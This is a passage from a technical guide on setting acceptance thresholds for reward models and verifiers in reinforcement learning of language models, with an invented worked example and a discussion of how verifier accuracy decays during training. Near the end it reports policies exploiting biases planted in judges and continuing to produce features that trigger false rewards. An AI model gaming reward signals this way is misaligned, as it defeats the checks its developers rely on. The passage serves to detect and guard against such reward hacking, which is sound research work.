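No precision or AUC is high enough for every project. Precision depends on the base rate, and how useful a given AUC is depends on the alternative and on how training uses the scores. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with a precision of 25 to 39 per cent that improved results in all 15 comparisons when researchers used its verdicts as weights in a vote, but discarding answers based on the same verdicts made results worse.

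They also cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Those numbers can't serve as a general rule, because a judge that rejects everything is 90 per cent accurate if a tenth of the policy's responses are correct.

A team can set its own cut-off from three quantities. The first is the J of the alternative, a checker or tests, measured on the same responses as the reward model's J. If the alternative is available and has the higher J, the team has no reason to replace it.

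If reward errors are random, an update needs about $1/J^2$ times as many responses to be as reliable as one with perfect rewards. A team that can generate at most four times as many responses therefore needs a J of at least 0.5, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83 if scores are normally distributed, as assumed earlier.

Finally, a team can convert the minimum J into error rates and, using the base rate, into precision. At a recall of 0.8, a J of 0.5 allows a false-positive rate of 0.3. Precision would then be 0.73 if half the responses are correct and 0.23 if a tenth are. A team that finds 0.23 too low, for example because it plans to fine-tune on the accepted responses, needs a stricter limit on false positives. The lower end of the confidence interval for J, not just the average, should be above the minimum.

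### An invented example

Suppose a team is considering an 8B reward model for GRPO. It has 10,000 mathematics problems, of which 4,000 have reference answers, and 5,000 programming problems with tests. Its budget requires a J of at least 0.5. The reward model passes the first three tests, and the fourth gives these results:

| Measure | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.20 |
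| Recall | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| False-positive rate | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Average AUC within prompts | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| AUC from length alone | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| J of the existing checker or tests | 0.90 | 0.88 |

On code, the reward model is no better than choosing the shorter program. Its precision of 0.24 is barely above the base rate, and training with it would take about 44 times as many responses as training with perfect rewards. The team rejects it for code without running the remaining evaluations and uses the programming tests as the reward signal instead.

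In mathematics, the interval for J runs from 0.54 to 0.66, so the reward model clears the minimum. The checker is still better wherever there is a reference answer, so the team uses it for those 4,000 problems. The other 6,000 need the reward model, but they may be a different kind of problem, so people label 200 responses to them and find that J is about the same. The model then passes the tests of altered inputs, best-of-N and speed, and in the pilot the policy's accuracy rises from 30 to 35 per cent.

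The team can mix these rewards in one GRPO run because each group of responses answers one prompt and gets its rewards from one source. In PPO, the team would first have to put the checker's and the reward model's scores on a common scale.

### Why approval expires

The error rates above hold for one policy at one time. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to write solutions and to judge them without a reference answer. Errors by stronger models were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those by Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, J would be only 0.17.

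Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to make an early error and then reason consistently from it. Correct responses are also rejected more often when the problem is harder. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study found that 49 per cent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems were rejected, compared with 0.6 per cent for the easiest quarter. A team that moves to harder prompts as its policy improves should therefore expect recall to fall.

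Precision can hide the decline. When a policy is right 30 per cent of the time, a verifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.32 has a precision of 0.55 and a J of 0.58. If the policy improves to 70 per cent while the verifier's recall rises to 1 and its false-positive rate rises to 0.83, precision increases to 0.74 but J falls to 0.17.

However, the study compared different models, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ more than a single policy changes during training. Evidence from training runs is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. In a run that used the policy's majority answer as the reference, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

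False positives did not become more common with MBPP's fixed tests. Zhang also found that they declined in one of three model families, and that the untrained policies already wrote the same kinds of faulty program. Xu and colleagues report that the share of prompts with at least one wrongly rejected response rose to about half during training, but that share is cumulative, so it could not have fallen. These few cases suggest that learned judges deteriorate more than fixed programs do, so a reward model needs closer monitoring.

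### Relabelling responses during training

The team can track the error rates by labelling a small random sample of new responses at regular intervals. It should sample accepted and rejected responses separately, since either group may be small, and scale each sample's results up to the whole group. Suppose the reward model accepts 400 of 1,000 recent responses, and the team labels 50 accepted and 50 rejected ones. If 30 of the 50 accepted responses are correct, about 240 of all 400 are. If 5 of the 50 rejected responses are correct, about 60 of all 600 are. Recall is then 240/300, or 0.80, the false-positive rate is 160/700, or 0.23, and J is 0.57.

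With only 50 labels, the 60 per cent figure for the accepted group is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. Pooling results from the last few checks reduces this uncertainty but makes a sudden change harder to see.

Cai and colleagues automated half of this procedure. They sent a random tenth of the checker's rejections to the small language model, multiplied the number it overturned by ten, and smoothed the resulting false-negative rate over time. One run took about 8,000 extra model calls. The method assumes that every accepted answer is correct, which is reasonable for a mathematics checker but not for a reward model. When they also used the estimate to reweight the updates, all four policies scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker alone. Those runs also left out GRPO's usual normalisation, so the reweighting may not account for the whole gain.

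How often to check depends on how quickly a policy can find a weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Policies exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. Checking every 20 updates, as in the pilot, would have allowed three checks before the first bias was exploited.

If J falls below the cut-off in one domain, the team should stop using the reward model there. It can label the new responses, retrain the reward model on them and repeat the acceptance tests from the fourth step. The team should also repeat these tests for any new policy, set of prompts or version of the reward model. Mixing in occasional trusted labels is a weaker remedy. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with learnable errors in which using a perfect checker on every tenth step made an otherwise lasting plateau temporary. Preventing a collapse required the checker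 on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that triggered the false reward.
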